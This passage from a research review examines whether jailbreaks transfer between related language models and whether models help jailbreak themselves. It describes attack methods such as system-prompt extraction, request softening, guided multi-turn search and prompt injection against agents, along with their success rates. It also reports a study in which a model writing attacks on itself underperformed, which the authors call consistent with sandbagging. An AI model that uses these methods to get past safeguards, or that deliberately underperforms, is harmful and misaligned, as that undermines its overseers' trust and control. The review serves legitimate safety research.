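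They do not directly compare same-family with cross-family pairs. Their result supports the idea that attacks transfer better within a family only to the extent that models in the same family represent text more similarly than unrelated models do.

### Distillation as a causal test

Similar models might share weaknesses for some other reason, such as being large and well trained. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues built attack strings on open models, including Vicuna, and found that they also worked on closed models, especially GPT-3.5. They suggested distillation as the cause, because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. This was a guess made after seeing the results, and GPT-3.5 may simply have been an easier target. The strings also worked on models from Anthropic and Google, whose answers had not been used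 to train Vicuna.

Angell and colleagues tested the idea on three student-teacher pairs of models from different families. They trained each student on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and added 5,120 of the student's own refusals to preserve its safeguards. The training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests or jailbreaks.

With Gemma 2 27B as the teacher and Qwen2.5 14B as the student, the overlap rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to about 59. In the other two pairs it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Transfer from student to teacher improved in all three pairs, both for the fixed set of prompts and for new attacks built on the student.

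This is good evidence that distillation can make a student more useful for finding a teacher's weaknesses, even when the training material contains nothing about refusal. It is less certain that the increased similarity caused the improvement, because training also changes which prompts work well against the student, and transfer is measured only on those prompts. Training a second student on a third model's harmless answers would show whether the gain is specific to the teacher. The experiment covered only three pairs, with one training run each.

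Distilling one model into another from the same family, for example an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model into a 3-billion-parameter one, barely changed their similarity. A plausible explanation from Angell and colleagues is that small models often learn from larger ones in their family or from the same data, so they may already be about as similar as their size allows. If so, models in the same family start out with much of what an unrelated student gains from distillation.

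### Shared data or shared weights

Comparing models within a commercial family cannot show which part of their common history matters, because they share data, methods and sometimes weights. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, separated these factors in small models. They started from 75 pre-trained models with one billion parameters each, three for each of 25 sets of pre-training data. The three models trained on each set differed only in their random seed, which determines a model's initial weights and the order in which it sees the data.

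Each of the 75 models then received the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from each of the resulting 150 models. For every pair of models, they calculated how closely the non-refusal rates agreed across prompts, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt. The last column of the table covers the prompts that one model failed to refuse at least nine times in ten, and gives the share that the other model also failed to refuse at least that often.

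| What the two models have in common | Correlation | Prompts that also reliably broke the other model |
|---|---|---|
| One pre-training run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same pre-training data, but separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Sharing a run made models' weaknesses much more similar than sharing only the data, which had a small effect. The order was the same for all 25 data sets. Even repeating a run with the same data and seed did not reproduce its weaknesses. Small differences in how the processors carry out the calculations were enough to produce a different model. The correlation between the two models' weaknesses was 0.844, only slightly above the 0.814 for different seeds on that data set.

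Models with different data have no common pre-training, yet their correlation is still 0.779. Some jailbreaks work on nearly every model, and most models refuse the plainest requests. On one group of prompts, Chang and colleagues subtracted the general strength of each jailbreak template and the general difficulty of each request. The gap in correlation between models that share a pre-training run and models that share only the data then grew from 0.210 to 0.525, so the more specific a weakness is, the more it is confined to models from the same run.

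*Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that the GPT models it tested had nearly identical weakness profiles across attack patterns and types of harm, with correlations around 0.9, and attributes this to shared design and training. Without the same figure for unrelated models, one cannot tell how much of the similarity is due to family. The Llama models in the study were less consistent, as Llama 3 8B was more vulnerable than its Llama 2 predecessors.

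Pre-training data had much more influence on how often a model was jailbroken than on which prompts jailbroke it. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the choice of data accounted for 49% of the variance in the models' average vulnerability, the pre-training run for 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%. In the additive model, high average vulnerability counts as target weakness. Two related models with the same pre-training data may therefore both be easy targets for any attacker without being especially easy targets for each other.

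The role of shared refusal data is still unclear. Chang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with different public safety data and found almost the same gap between shared and separate runs (0.178, compared with 0.175). But in every comparison, both models had learned to refuse from the same data. This shared data may explain part of the high correlation between otherwise unrelated models. Comparing models with different refusal data would show how much.

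The results may not carry over to large models, since the largest in the study had one billion parameters. Some of the 25 data sets may also overlap, which would make the effect of the data look smaller. The automatic judge missed many refusals. Its average non-refusal rate was 53%, which fell to 28% after a check against human labels. But the advantage of a shared run remained when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand.

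If large models behave the same way, the advantage from shared weaknesses would remain almost complete for a fine-tuned copy of the target and drop steeply for a sibling that the developer had trained from scratch, rather than shrinking gradually as the models become less related. If the advantage came from self-knowledge instead, it would drop steeply as soon as the weights changed at all. An attacker fine-tuned from the target's weights would therefore test the two explanations better than a sibling of another size.

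Out of 91 jailbreak templates, the one that worked best on one model also worked best on a second model in 67% of comparisons when both came from the same training run, but in only 27% when they came from separate runs on the same data. A developer that saves its most effective attacks from one release and tries them on a separately trained successor may therefore record an improvement only because the successor is vulnerable to different attacks.

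### Models built from the same weights

Studies of larger models have also found that weaknesses survive when developers build new models from existing weights. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) built attack strings on several released models and tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each. Strings built on a version's parent model transferred markedly better than strings built on unrelated models. The researchers could also use the parent's internal representations to predict which attacks that worked on the parent would transfer. This fits Angell and colleagues' emphasis on how models represent text.

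*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) extends this to merged models, which combine the weights of several fine-tuned versions of one original model. A single attack string, built without access to the merged models, worked on different merges as long as they came from the same original. The attack was designed to find such shared weaknesses, and the success of ordinary attacks varied a good deal between families of merges.

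Image jailbreaks can transfer poorly even between related models. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, attacked more than 40 open models that accept both images and text, adjusting an image step by step until a model complied with harmful requests. This always worked on the model under attack, but the image had almost no effect on other models, even those with the same image component or the same language model.

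In these experiments, image jailbreaks transferred partially, and only between nearly identical models. Several models started from the same weights, but one was trained on a certain data set and the others on that set plus more data. An image built on the first model raised the others' harmfulness scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model itself. Images also lost most of their effect as a model continued to train on the same data. Images built on eight close relatives at once worked almost fully on most of the held-out relatives, but never on one that had gone through an additional training stage.

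These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers stress that other image attacks might transfer. Attack images also differ greatly from the messages that an attacking language model writes. Still, the pattern resembles the results of Chang and colleagues' text experiments, where sharing an origin mattered much less than sharing trained weights.

### Transfer of a learned attack strategy

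A trained attacker can apply a way of conducting a conversation to a new target, which is closer to what a sibling model needs in order to attack than the fixed text of a finished attack. In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) introduced TRACE, a training method that rewards an attacker for successful conversations and gives more credit to the turns that contributed most. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, against different targets, then tested each copy on models it had not been trained against.

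The table gives success rates on 159 HarmBench goals, with up to five turns per conversation. Each figure averages three attempts per goal. Bold marks the target the attacker trained against.

| Attacker's training | Against Qwen2.5-7B | Against gpt-oss-20b | Against Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 22.6% | 23.1% |
| Against Qwen2.5-7B | **87.8%** | 43.2% | 45.3% |
| Against gpt-oss-20b | 85.3% | **82.4%** | 56.0% |
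| Against Llama-3.1-8B | 89.3% | 49.9% | **80.1%** |

The attacker trained against Qwen2.5-7B also succeeded on 64.2% of goals against Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the same family that is about ten times larger. Its success rate was 19 to 21 percentage points lower against gpt-oss-20b (an open model from OpenAI) and Llama-3.1-8B. He et al. take this as a sign that models in one family share some of their safety behaviour.

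Target weakness could explain the gap just as well. Qwen2.5-7B was an easy target for every trained attacker, including those that had never been trained against a Qwen model. An untrained attacker's odds of success were about 2.7 times as high against it as against the other two targets. The odds against Qwen2.5-72B were only 2.2 to 2.4 times as high. If the larger Qwen model was as weak relative to the other targets as the smaller one, that would account for the whole gap.

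The attacker is itself a Qwen model, so the apparent weakness of Qwen2.5-7B might partly be a family effect. But GPT-4o, an unrelated attacker using the Crescendo method, also succeeded more often against Qwen2.5-7B (64% of goals) than against Llama-3.1-8B (23%) or gpt-oss-20b (11%). There is no result for Qwen2.5-72B with any other attacker. Larger models are usually harder to jailbreak, so Qwen2.5-72B may not be as weak as Qwen2.5-7B, in which case some of the gap may be due to shared weaknesses.

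The size of the gap also depends on whether the attacker was penalized during training for messages that the target refused. He and colleagues found that this penalty made attackers better against their training target but worse against others. The attacker behind the Qwen figures was apparently trained with the penalty. In a separate comparison, removing it raised success against gpt-oss-20b from 41.4% to 66.2%, slightly more than the 64.2% against Qwen2.5-72B. The paper does not report results for an attacker without the penalty against the larger Qwen model, so the family gap might have persisted at higher success rates or disappeared.

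Results for other families are just as mixed:

| Trained against | Relatives of the training target |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B 70.7%, Qwen2.5-32B 67.3%, Qwen2.5-72B 64.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b 75.5%, GPT-4.1 mini 76.1%, GPT-4o 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 4B 80.5%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 68.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 70.2% |

The attacker trained against gpt-oss-20b did better against other OpenAI models than against Llama-3.1-8B (56.0%), but worse than against the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B (85.3%). A target's family alone would not have been enough to predict how well the attack would transfer.

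The attacker succeeded more often against the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model (80.5% of goals) than against the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model it had trained against (76.5%). This fits the capability gap, since the smaller model is less capable. The difference is small, and it disappears when the attacker has three tries per goal (91.8% for the smaller model and 92.5% for the larger).

Results on Google's Gemini models provide the clearest evidence against a large family advantage. He and colleagues trained one attacker against two models unrelated to Gemini, gpt-oss-20b and Llama-3.1-8B. It succeeded on 79.7% of goals against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 77.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 68.8% and 70.2% for the attacker trained against Gemma, which Google builds from the same research as Gemini. Neither attacker had the refusal penalty. With the penalty, the Gemma-trained attacker succeeded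 on only 31.2% of goals against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a lower rate than the Qwen-trained attacker achieved against models from other families.

Training against the exact target clearly helps in some cases. Against gpt-oss-20b and Llama-3.1-8B, the attacker that had trained on the target did far better than the others. This shows that an attacker can learn one model's weaknesses, but not that related models share them. He et al. also caution that their confidence intervals do not include variation between training runs, which could be considerable when each attacker comes from a single run.

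### Attacks on many models at once

If models in the same family share weaknesses, an attacker who needs only one of several models to fail should gain less from a group of related models than from a group of unrelated ones. Xiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured this gain in *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models*. They attacked each model in a group separately and counted a goal as a success if at least one model gave a harmful answer. The models date from 2023 and 2024.

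For models that accept images, the gain from attacking a group instead of only its most vulnerable member was smaller when the models were more closely related. On AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, the most vulnerable of four models from different families failed on 74.0% of requests and the group as a whole failed on 93.3%, a gain of 19.3 percentage points. The gain was 10.5 points within the LLaVA family and 3.9 points for two LLaVA models of the same version.

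These gains are hard to compare directly, because the same-version group had only two members and because a group whose weakest model already fails on most goals has little room to get worse. A fairer comparison starts from what would happen if the models failed independently. The group would then resist a goal only if every model did, so

expected group rate = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₘ)

where p₁ to pₘ are the success rates against the individual models. The last column below gives the actual gain over the most vulnerable single model as a share of the gain expected under independence. A low share means that the models tended to fail on the same goals. The expected rates and the shares follow from Xiang and colleagues' published figures.

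| Group | Most vulnerable model | Expected for the group | Actual for the group | Share of the expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: four families | 46.2% | 81.5% | 75.0% | 82% |
| Text: four Llama models | 28.8% | 56.6% | 39.3% | 38% |
| Images: four families | 74.0% | 98.0% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Images: four LLaVA models | 78.9% | 95.4% | 89.4% | 64% |
| Images: two LLaVA models of one version | 36.5% | 46.2% | 40.4% | 40% |

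Related models overlap more on this measure too. The difference is largest for the text models. It persists with a stronger attack method, where the shares are 52% across families and 31% within the Llama family.

The low figure for the two LLaVA models of one version is less convincing. Xiang and colleagues also tested all six pairs of the four unrelated image models, and the same calculation gives shares between 33% and 78%. Two of these unrelated pairs overlapped more than the same-version pair. Much of the apparent effect of sharing a version may therefore come from having two models in the group instead of four.

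General robustness may explain part of the overlap within the Llama family. Models that resist most attacks tend to fail on the same few easy goals, whether or not they are related, and the Llama models had lower individual failure rates than the mixed group. Comparing them with equally robust models from four different families would help show whether robustness contributes to the overlap.

The overlap also differs from the transfer that Angell and colleagues measured, because Xiang and colleagues built a separate attack for each model. Two models that failed on the same goal may have failed under different attacks. The overlap is in which harmful requests the models can be made to answer, and shared refusal data could plausibly influence that even when an attack's wording works on only one model.

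In a further experiment, Xiang and colleagues trained attack generators on open models and used them against four closed ones. For three of the four, they used an open model from the same developer, pairing Qwen2-VL with Qwen-VL-Max, GLM-4V-9B with GLM-4V-Plus, and Gemma 3 with Gemini 1.5 Pro. These pairings worked better than random ones, but they give no figures for the random pairings, so the size of the advantage is unknown. GPT-4o had no relative among the open models, so they paired it with MiniGPT-4, which earlier researchers had often used for this purpose. The attack succeeded on 55.2% of goals against GPT-4o, compared with 51.2% against Qwen-VL-Max and 46.1% against Gemini 1.5 Pro.

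## Methods in which a model helps to jailbreak itself

In some attacks, the target model does part of the attacker's work. It may reword a request it has just refused, or write material the rest of the attack builds on. Papers on these methods often report success rates above 90%, and several assume that the methods work because a model has information about its own limits. A high success rate cannot confirm this, because the same steps might work just as well if another capable model did the target's part of the work.

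### The helper-swap control

The obvious test is to replace the helper with another model while keeping the target, goals, instructions, number of attempts and final judge the same. If success falls, the original helper contributed something that the replacement could not. The difference might only be better writing or greater willingness to help, so the swap has to be made in both directions to give the two-by-two grid needed to estimate the family effect g.

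The replacement also has to take part while the attack is running. Researchers more often test transfer, by taking the finished prompt from an attack on one model and sending it to another. Transfer tests are biased towards the attack succeeding on the original target, because the attack loop revised the prompt until it worked on that target and did not revise it for the second model. The same bias would appear if the helper were unrelated to the target.

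If the helper and the target share a session, the target's own earlier text is in the conversation when it answers. The presence of that text alone may make a harmful answer more likely. A researcher could separate this effect from any benefit of using the same model by inserting another model's text as if the target had written it.

### GPT-4V and its system prompt

The assumption of self-knowledge appeared in this literature by November 2023. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) attacked GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, in *Jailbreaking GPT-4V via Self-Adversarial Attacks with System Prompts*. OpenAI had trained the model not to identify real people in photographs. The researchers used 100 photographs of well-known people and counted an attack as successful if the model gave any real person's name, right or wrong. This is a much narrower kind of jailbreak than getting instructions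 for a crime.

The researchers first got GPT-4V to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that OpenAI places before each conversation. They gave this text to a helper model, which looked for weak points and wrote a jailbreak prompt for GPT-4V. If the prompt failed, the helper was given GPT-4V's reply and tried again. The paper mostly describes the helper as GPT-4V itself, but in places as GPT-4, which would make it a different model from the same family.

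Wu and colleagues chose this design partly because, they said, a model can jailbreak itself, "understanding its own safety alignment better than that of other models". They did not test this by trying another helper. In describing the method, they report a success rate of about 39% within two rounds, but in their later analysis they give 12% after one round and 27% after two. These figures are the share of runs that produced a working prompt. They also measured the share of photographs for which the target gave a name, which was 59% in English, 5% in Chinese and 0% in Thai. After the researchers improved the prompts by hand, the English figure rose to 99%.

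In a control experiment in the paper, the helper had no access to the system prompt and produced no working prompts within two rounds. The useful information therefore seems to have come from the system prompt, which any other capable model could also have read. If GPT-4V knew much about its own safety training, it would probably have succeeded at least occasionally without the leaked system prompt, although two rounds gave it little opportunity.

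### GPT-4 as attacker and target

*GPT-4 Jailbreaks Itself with Near-Perfect Success Using Self-Explanation* (Ramesh, Dou and Xu, 2024) describes a two-stage method in which the same model is both attacker and target. In the first stage, the model explains why a request failed and rewrites it, for up to four rounds. In the second, it revises its own answer to make it more harmful. The method does not need a leaked system prompt.

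A human annotator scored the results on 50 goals from AdvBench. The method succeeded on 98% of goals with GPT-4 and 92% with GPT-4 Turbo, using an average of 6.7 and 5.3 queries respectively. PAIR, with the much weaker Vicuna-13B as the attacker, had success rates of 60% and 44%. This comparison provides little evidence about self-attacks, because the two methods differ in both procedure and attacker. Ramesh and colleagues also took the PAIR figures from a 2023 paper, so the GPT-4 Turbo figure cannot be for the April 2024 version that they used.

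They also sent the finished prompts to other models. In the table, bold marks the model that had refined the prompts for itself.

| Prompts refined by | GPT-4 Turbo as target | GPT-4 as target | Claude 3 Opus as target | Claude 3 Sonnet as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | **92%** | 76% | 80% | 92% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | **98%** | 72% | 94% |

Ramesh and colleagues call the difference between the two GPT-4 models a "self-jailbreak effect". The difference is large. The formula for g gives 1.96 for those four cells, an odds ratio of about 7, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2 to 24 if the cells are independent. But this is a transfer test. The loop stopped refining a prompt once the original model had given an answer of at least 20 words, so the prompts were selected for getting past that model's refusals. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-4 Turbo refined prompts using the other's replies,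 and without those two runs the effect could come entirely from the revision process.

The second stage makes the comparison harder still to interpret, because the target always revised its own answer, even when the prompt came from another model. Revision often worked without the first stage. When the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo a harmless text to revise, it produced a harmful answer on 80% of goals. The rate was about the same (78%) with prompts refined by GPT-4, so those prompts seem to have added nothing. GPT-4 Turbo's own prompts raised it to 92%, a difference of only six goals out of 50. When GPT-4 was the target, revising a harmless text worked on 50% of goals, so the first stage contributed more than it did against GPT-4 Turbo.

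The results for Claude 3 Opus come closest to a test that changes only the helper, and they suggest that self-help has no advantage. In a preliminary experiment, the Claude 3 models resisted the first stage when they had to rewrite requests for themselves. With prompts from GPT-4 Turbo, the attack succeeded against Opus on 80% of goals. The second stage cannot explain this result, because it never succeeded against Opus when started from a harmless text. Ramesh and colleagues do not report a success rate for the Claude models' own attempts, or say whether the models refused to rewrite the requests or rewrote them badly.

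The method also worked better with more capable models. It succeeded on 18% of goals with Llama 3 8B and 44% with Llama 3 70B. With Llama 3.1, the rates were 62% for the 8B model and 94% for the 70B model. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to the better models following the attack's instructions more closely. As with the self-attack trend at Scale AI, a higher rate may therefore reflect a better helper rather than a weaker target. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the success rates don't describe current models.

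### Softening a request in a separate session

In *Self-HarmLLM* (Kim, Park and Choi, 2025), the model contributes less. One session, the helper, rewrites a harmful request in milder language, and a fresh session of the same model, the target, receives the result. The helper does not receive the target's answer and gets no second attempt. This makes the experiment cleaner than a loop, because the rewritten request is the only part of the target's context that comes from the helper.

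Kim and colleagues tested three models on 110 requests from 11 categories of harm. They compared the original requests with softened versions that the helper wrote either from instructions alone or with some examples. An automatic scorer counted an answer as a jailbreak if it contained no stock refusal phrase, and human annotators then judged the same material. Each cell gives the automatic success rate over all 110 requests, followed by the human one.

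| Model | Original request | Softened, instructions only | Softened, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% / 5% | 92% / 21% | 75% / 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% / 2% | 52% / 5% | 51% / 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 98% / 44% | 95% / 34% | 98% / 41% |

Across the six conditions with softened requests, the success rate was on average 52 percentage points higher under automatic scoring than under human scoring. The automatic scorer missed refusals in unusual wording and counted harmless answers as successes. Its errors also made the examples appear to lower the success rate of the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, when they had raised it.

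Misjudged answers explain only part of the gap. The annotators first decided whether each rewritten request kept its harmful intent while disguising it, and counted only answers to requests that passed. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and instructions alone, 32 of the 110 rewrites passed, and 23 of those 32 got a harmful answer. Because harmful answers to badly disguised requests did not count, the human figures may slightly understate how often the target gave harmful answers.

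Most of the variation came from the quality of the rewriting. The share of acceptable rewrites ranged from 12% to 65% across conditions, while the success rate on those rewrites varied less, from 46% to 72%. A better writer might therefore have helped more than the target itself did. Kim and colleagues assumed that a model best understands the boundaries of its own responses, but they did not try any other helper.

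The researchers found that softening the wording of a request can help to jailbreak a model, at least with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. It did not help with the DeepSeek model, which gave harmful answers to 48 of the original requests but only 37 or 45 of the softened ones. The researchers describe their work as a toy-level study, with one attempt per request and few annotators. None of the three models was near the frontier when the paper appeared in November 2025.

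### Building an attack from the target's own text

Kulshreshtha, Hegde and colleagues (2026) describe their method in *Multi-Turn Jailbreaking of Aligned LLMs via Lexical Anchor Tree Search* as needing no attacker model. Instead, the target itself writes sample requests and answers within one conversation, and a search program steers these towards the goal by having the target add words that are still missing. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, only repairs the format of the output.

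The first version of the paper, from January 2026, covered nine models and reported an average success rate of 91.2% on AdvBench. A revised version dropped two older models with weak safeguards and added four others, for a total of 11, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The average rose to 94.7%, with about 7.9 calls to the target per successful attack. The number of calls ranged from 3.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 22.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. These counts exclude calls to the judges and for format repair. Including them, the total with three judges was about 104 calls per success.

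These success rates are more reliable than the automatic ones in *Self-HarmLLM*. Two annotators checked 120 recorded successes against GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, and 94.2% were harmful according to the final labels. They did not check recorded failures or results for the other nine models.

Kulshreshtha and colleagues obtained the opening exchange once for each target, then placed it at the start of every attack. A refusal to produce this exchange therefore could not lower the success rate, which measures how often the attack works once the target has produced it. The rate also assumes an attacker who can write the model's side of the conversation, which an ordinary chat window does not allow.

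None of the ablations used a model other than the target as the writer. The researchers changed one part of the method at a time, varying the depth and breadth of the search, the rule for choosing words, and the mix of harmless and harmful material in the opening. In the first version of the paper, increasing the depth from one to two raised success against GPT-4o from 12% to 78%, and increasing it from one to five raised success against Claude Opus 4.5 from 7% to 61%. Gradual steering over several turns could explain such gains even if the target had no self-knowledge.

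Comparing the method with attacks that use a separate attacker model also does not isolate the effect of which model writes the attack, because the rest of the procedure changes too. Even so, the method's advantage was small against the hardest target, Claude Opus 4.5. On AdvBench, the first version reports 61.4% against that model, compared with 58.9% for ActorAttack, a multi-turn method with a separate attacker.

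A partial helper swap would be easy here because the researchers already insert the opening exchange as fixed text. They could insert an opening written by a different model and leave the rest of the attack unchanged. If the attack succeeded just as often, it would not matter that the target wrote the original opening. The target would still write the later material, so testing the whole method would require a different model to write that too.

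### When the target also chooses the questions

*Involuntary Jailbreak* (Guo, Li and Kankanhalli, 2026) leaves even the choice of harmful request to the target. A single fixed prompt has the model write ten questions that a model ought to refuse, along with answers to them. The model is therefore both helper and target within a single reply, not just within the same session.

In the first version of the paper, from August 2025, Guo and colleagues sent the prompt to each model 100 times. They counted an attempt as a success if Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, classified at least one of the ten answers as unsafe. The attack typically succeeded in more than 90 of the 100 attempts on leading models of the time, such as Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-4.1.

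Each attempt in effect succeeds if any of its ten answers is unsafe, so a 90% rate on this measure is quite different from a 90% rate on a fixed set of goals. If the answers were independent, a 20% chance of each being unsafe would be enough for a rate of 89%. The actual rates per answer were higher, but they differed much more between models than the headline rates did. Of 1,000 answers from each model, 853 were unsafe for GPT-4.1, 752 for Grok 4 and 601 for Claude Opus 4.1.

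The questions also differ between models and between attempts, whereas a goal-based rate covers a fixed list. The target could return to the same few subjects every time, and most of the unsafe answers concerned non-violent crime. Only one of GPT-4.1's 853 unsafe answers was about self-harm, but when the researchers told it to write about self-harm, 67 of 100 answers were unsafe. The subjects a model chooses are therefore a poor guide to where its safeguards are weak.

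A model can also score low for reasons other than robustness. Llama 3.3 70B wrote only harmless questions, so it had nothing to refuse. Some smaller models mostly repeated the instructions. OpenAI's o1 and o3 did resist the attack, but they often refused even when the researchers removed the harmful part of the prompt.

Some models, including Grok 4, Qwen 3 and Gemini 2.5, labelled about as many of their own questions unsafe as the judge labelled answers unsafe. These models could apparently recognise questions they were supposed to refuse. Recognising such questions is weaker than knowing which of them the model would answer anyway, which an attacker would need to know to choose a good line of attack.

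Guo and colleagues did not separate the two contributions. One could separate them by having several models write questions and putting every question to every model in the same format. If models answered their own questions more often than other models' questions of similar severity, that would suggest a family effect. This test would also give a rate per question, which is easier to compare with other studies.

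### A direct swap

*For Research Purpose Only* (2026), published in November, tests a two-stage attack in which the target always carries out the second stage. Unlike the other studies, it compares a version in which the target also carries out the first stage with one in which GPT-4o does.

GPT-4o was generally the better helper against several commercial models with strong safeguards, though the size of its advantage varied by target. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, had the highest success rate according to the GPT-4 judge when GPT-4o helped. A large advantage for models helping to attack themselves should have appeared in these results, unless something else outweighed it.

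GPT-4o's greater willingness to help may have outweighed it. A target with strong safeguards may refuse some of the first-stage work, as refusal-trained attackers often do, while an older model may comply. General ability probably isn't the explanation, since GPT-4o is a 2024 model and less capable than Gemini 3 Pro.

The swap was also made in only one direction, so GPT-4o may be a good helper against any target. When the target is another OpenAI model, GPT-4o belongs to the same family, so replacing the target with GPT-4o as the helper compares the target with a related model rather than a related model with an unrelated one.

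The table compares the six studies by the control they used and what their results can support.

| Study and the helper's task | Relation of helper to target | Another helper tried? | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues: write prompts from the system prompt | Same model in a separate role, or possibly a sibling | No | A leaked system prompt helps an attacker |
| Ramesh and colleagues: rewrite requests, then revise answers | Same model in both roles | Only through finished prompts | Prompts work best on the model they were refined against; outside help can work where self-help fails |
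| Kim and colleagues: soften a request | Same model, separate sessions | No | Rewording helps against some models; scoring by refusal phrases greatly overstates success |
| Kulshreshtha and colleagues: write material for a guided search | Same model, same session | No | Gradual steering works on most models tested |
| Guo and colleagues: write questions and answers | Same model, same reply | No | Many models will produce some unsafe content of their own choosing |
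| *For Research Purpose Only*: carry out the first stage | Target itself or GPT-4o | Yes, in one direction | The target is often not the best helper against itself |

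## Whether a model knows its own weak points

A model that attacks a copy of itself could draw on three sources of information about the target. The first is its own weights, which may hold information that no other model can use, for instance if the model can work out internally how it would answer a request. The second is public text, such as a paper about jailbreaks that worked on its predecessor. The third is the session from an earlier failed attack, which contains the target's reasoning and the results of any tools it used.

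Only knowledge in the weights would give a fresh copy of the target an advantage over an equally capable outsider with the same information. An outsider can learn from the same public text. A newer outsider may have learned more about the target's weaknesses from that text, because developers usually collect a model's pre-training data before its release, when nobody has written about its weaknesses yet. A fresh copy can see the target's session only if the attack program passes on a record of it, and the program could pass the same record to an outsider.

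Self-attack experiments usually combine these sources. Kritz and colleagues' attackers had access to their own earlier failures. Wu and colleagues claimed that GPT-4V understands its safety training better than other models do, and based this on attacks that used a leaked system prompt.

### Criticism from inside the target's session

Kang and colleagues come closest to measuring how much session access helps an attacker. They split the attacker's work between a critic, which explains why the last attack failed, and a proposer, which writes the next one. Each role can run in the target's own session or a separate one, and they tested three of the four possible combinations. All the roles used the same model, so even a critic in a separate session was a copy of the target.

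The tests came from DTAP-Bench, a benchmark that simulates the software an agent might use in telecoms, office workflows, customer management and coding. Its judge checks the state of the simulated system, so an attack counts as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful task. Some attacks were direct requests from a malicious user, and others were prompt injections (planted instructions). The table gives the share of tasks on which the attack succeeded, for GPT-5.1 in two agent frameworks and Gemini 3.1 Pro in one.

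| Critic | Proposer | All tasks | Direct requests | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate session | Separate session | 57.3% | 73.1% | 49.4% |
| Target's session | Separate session | 63.2% | 76.0% | 56.8% |
| Target's session | Target's session | 46.2% | 53.7% | 42.8% |

Moving the criticism into the target's session raised the success rate by 5.9 percentage points. Both critics had the same weights, so knowledge in the weights cannot explain this gain. But the separate critic had only the record that the attack program passed on, while the target's session still contained the whole attempt. The gain was larger for planted instructions, where a failure often depends on tool results and other details that a record can leave out.

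A further experiment removed the target's reasoning from its session before asking for criticism. With Claude Opus 4.7, success fell from 42% to 25% on direct requests and from 31% to 17% on planted instructions. With GPT-5.1, it fell from 71% to 65% and from 82% to 67%. These drops support the idea that the useful information was in the session. Another model could also read that reasoning if the agent framework exposed it. Kang and colleagues did not give a separate critic the complete session, which would have shown whether access to the session accounts for the entire gain.

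The gain from the target's criticism appeared in all six combinations of model, framework and type of attack, but ranged from 1.0 to 16.2 points. The paper does not give the number of tasks, so readers cannot calculate confidence intervals. The largest gain in any domain was 22.3 points, for direct requests in office workflows. That figure is hard to check because the detailed results for workflows are identical to those for telecoms, apparently by mistake.

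The target's session was much worse at writing the next attack, partly because of the rise in refusals described earlier. That rise varied greatly between frameworks. In one, GPT-5.1 went from almost no refusals to refusing on 84.0% of tasks when its own session had to write the attack. In the other, it refused on only 3.6%, yet success on direct requests still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues call this consistent with sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability, but do not claim to have shown intent.

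This handicap was smaller in a follow-up with GPT-5.5, at 2.4 to 10.6 points. Kang and colleagues report that the three arrangements ranked in the same order as before, but this holds only for the top-ranked one. In three of the four GPT-5.5 settings, having the target's session do both jobs worked better than using two separate sessions.

The study therefore shows that a target can help diagnose its own failures, and that an attack program should use it for this. Because no model from another family took part, the study does not show that a copy of the target makes a better attacker than an unrelated model. A first test would be to replace the separate critic with an unrelated model and give it the same record.

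### Models that predict their own behaviour

Better evidence for knowledge in the weights comes from research on introspection, meaning a model's ability to report facts about itself that an outsider could not work out. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict, without first reasoning in writing, properties of their answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether the answer would be an even number or what its second character would be. They then gave the model the prompt in a separate session and checked the prediction against its answer.

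The researchers fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned other models on the same number of examples of that model's behaviour. If predictions depended only on the training examples, a model should have no consistent advantage in predicting itself. The table shows accuracy on kinds of task that were not in the training examples.

| Predictor | Predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
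|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

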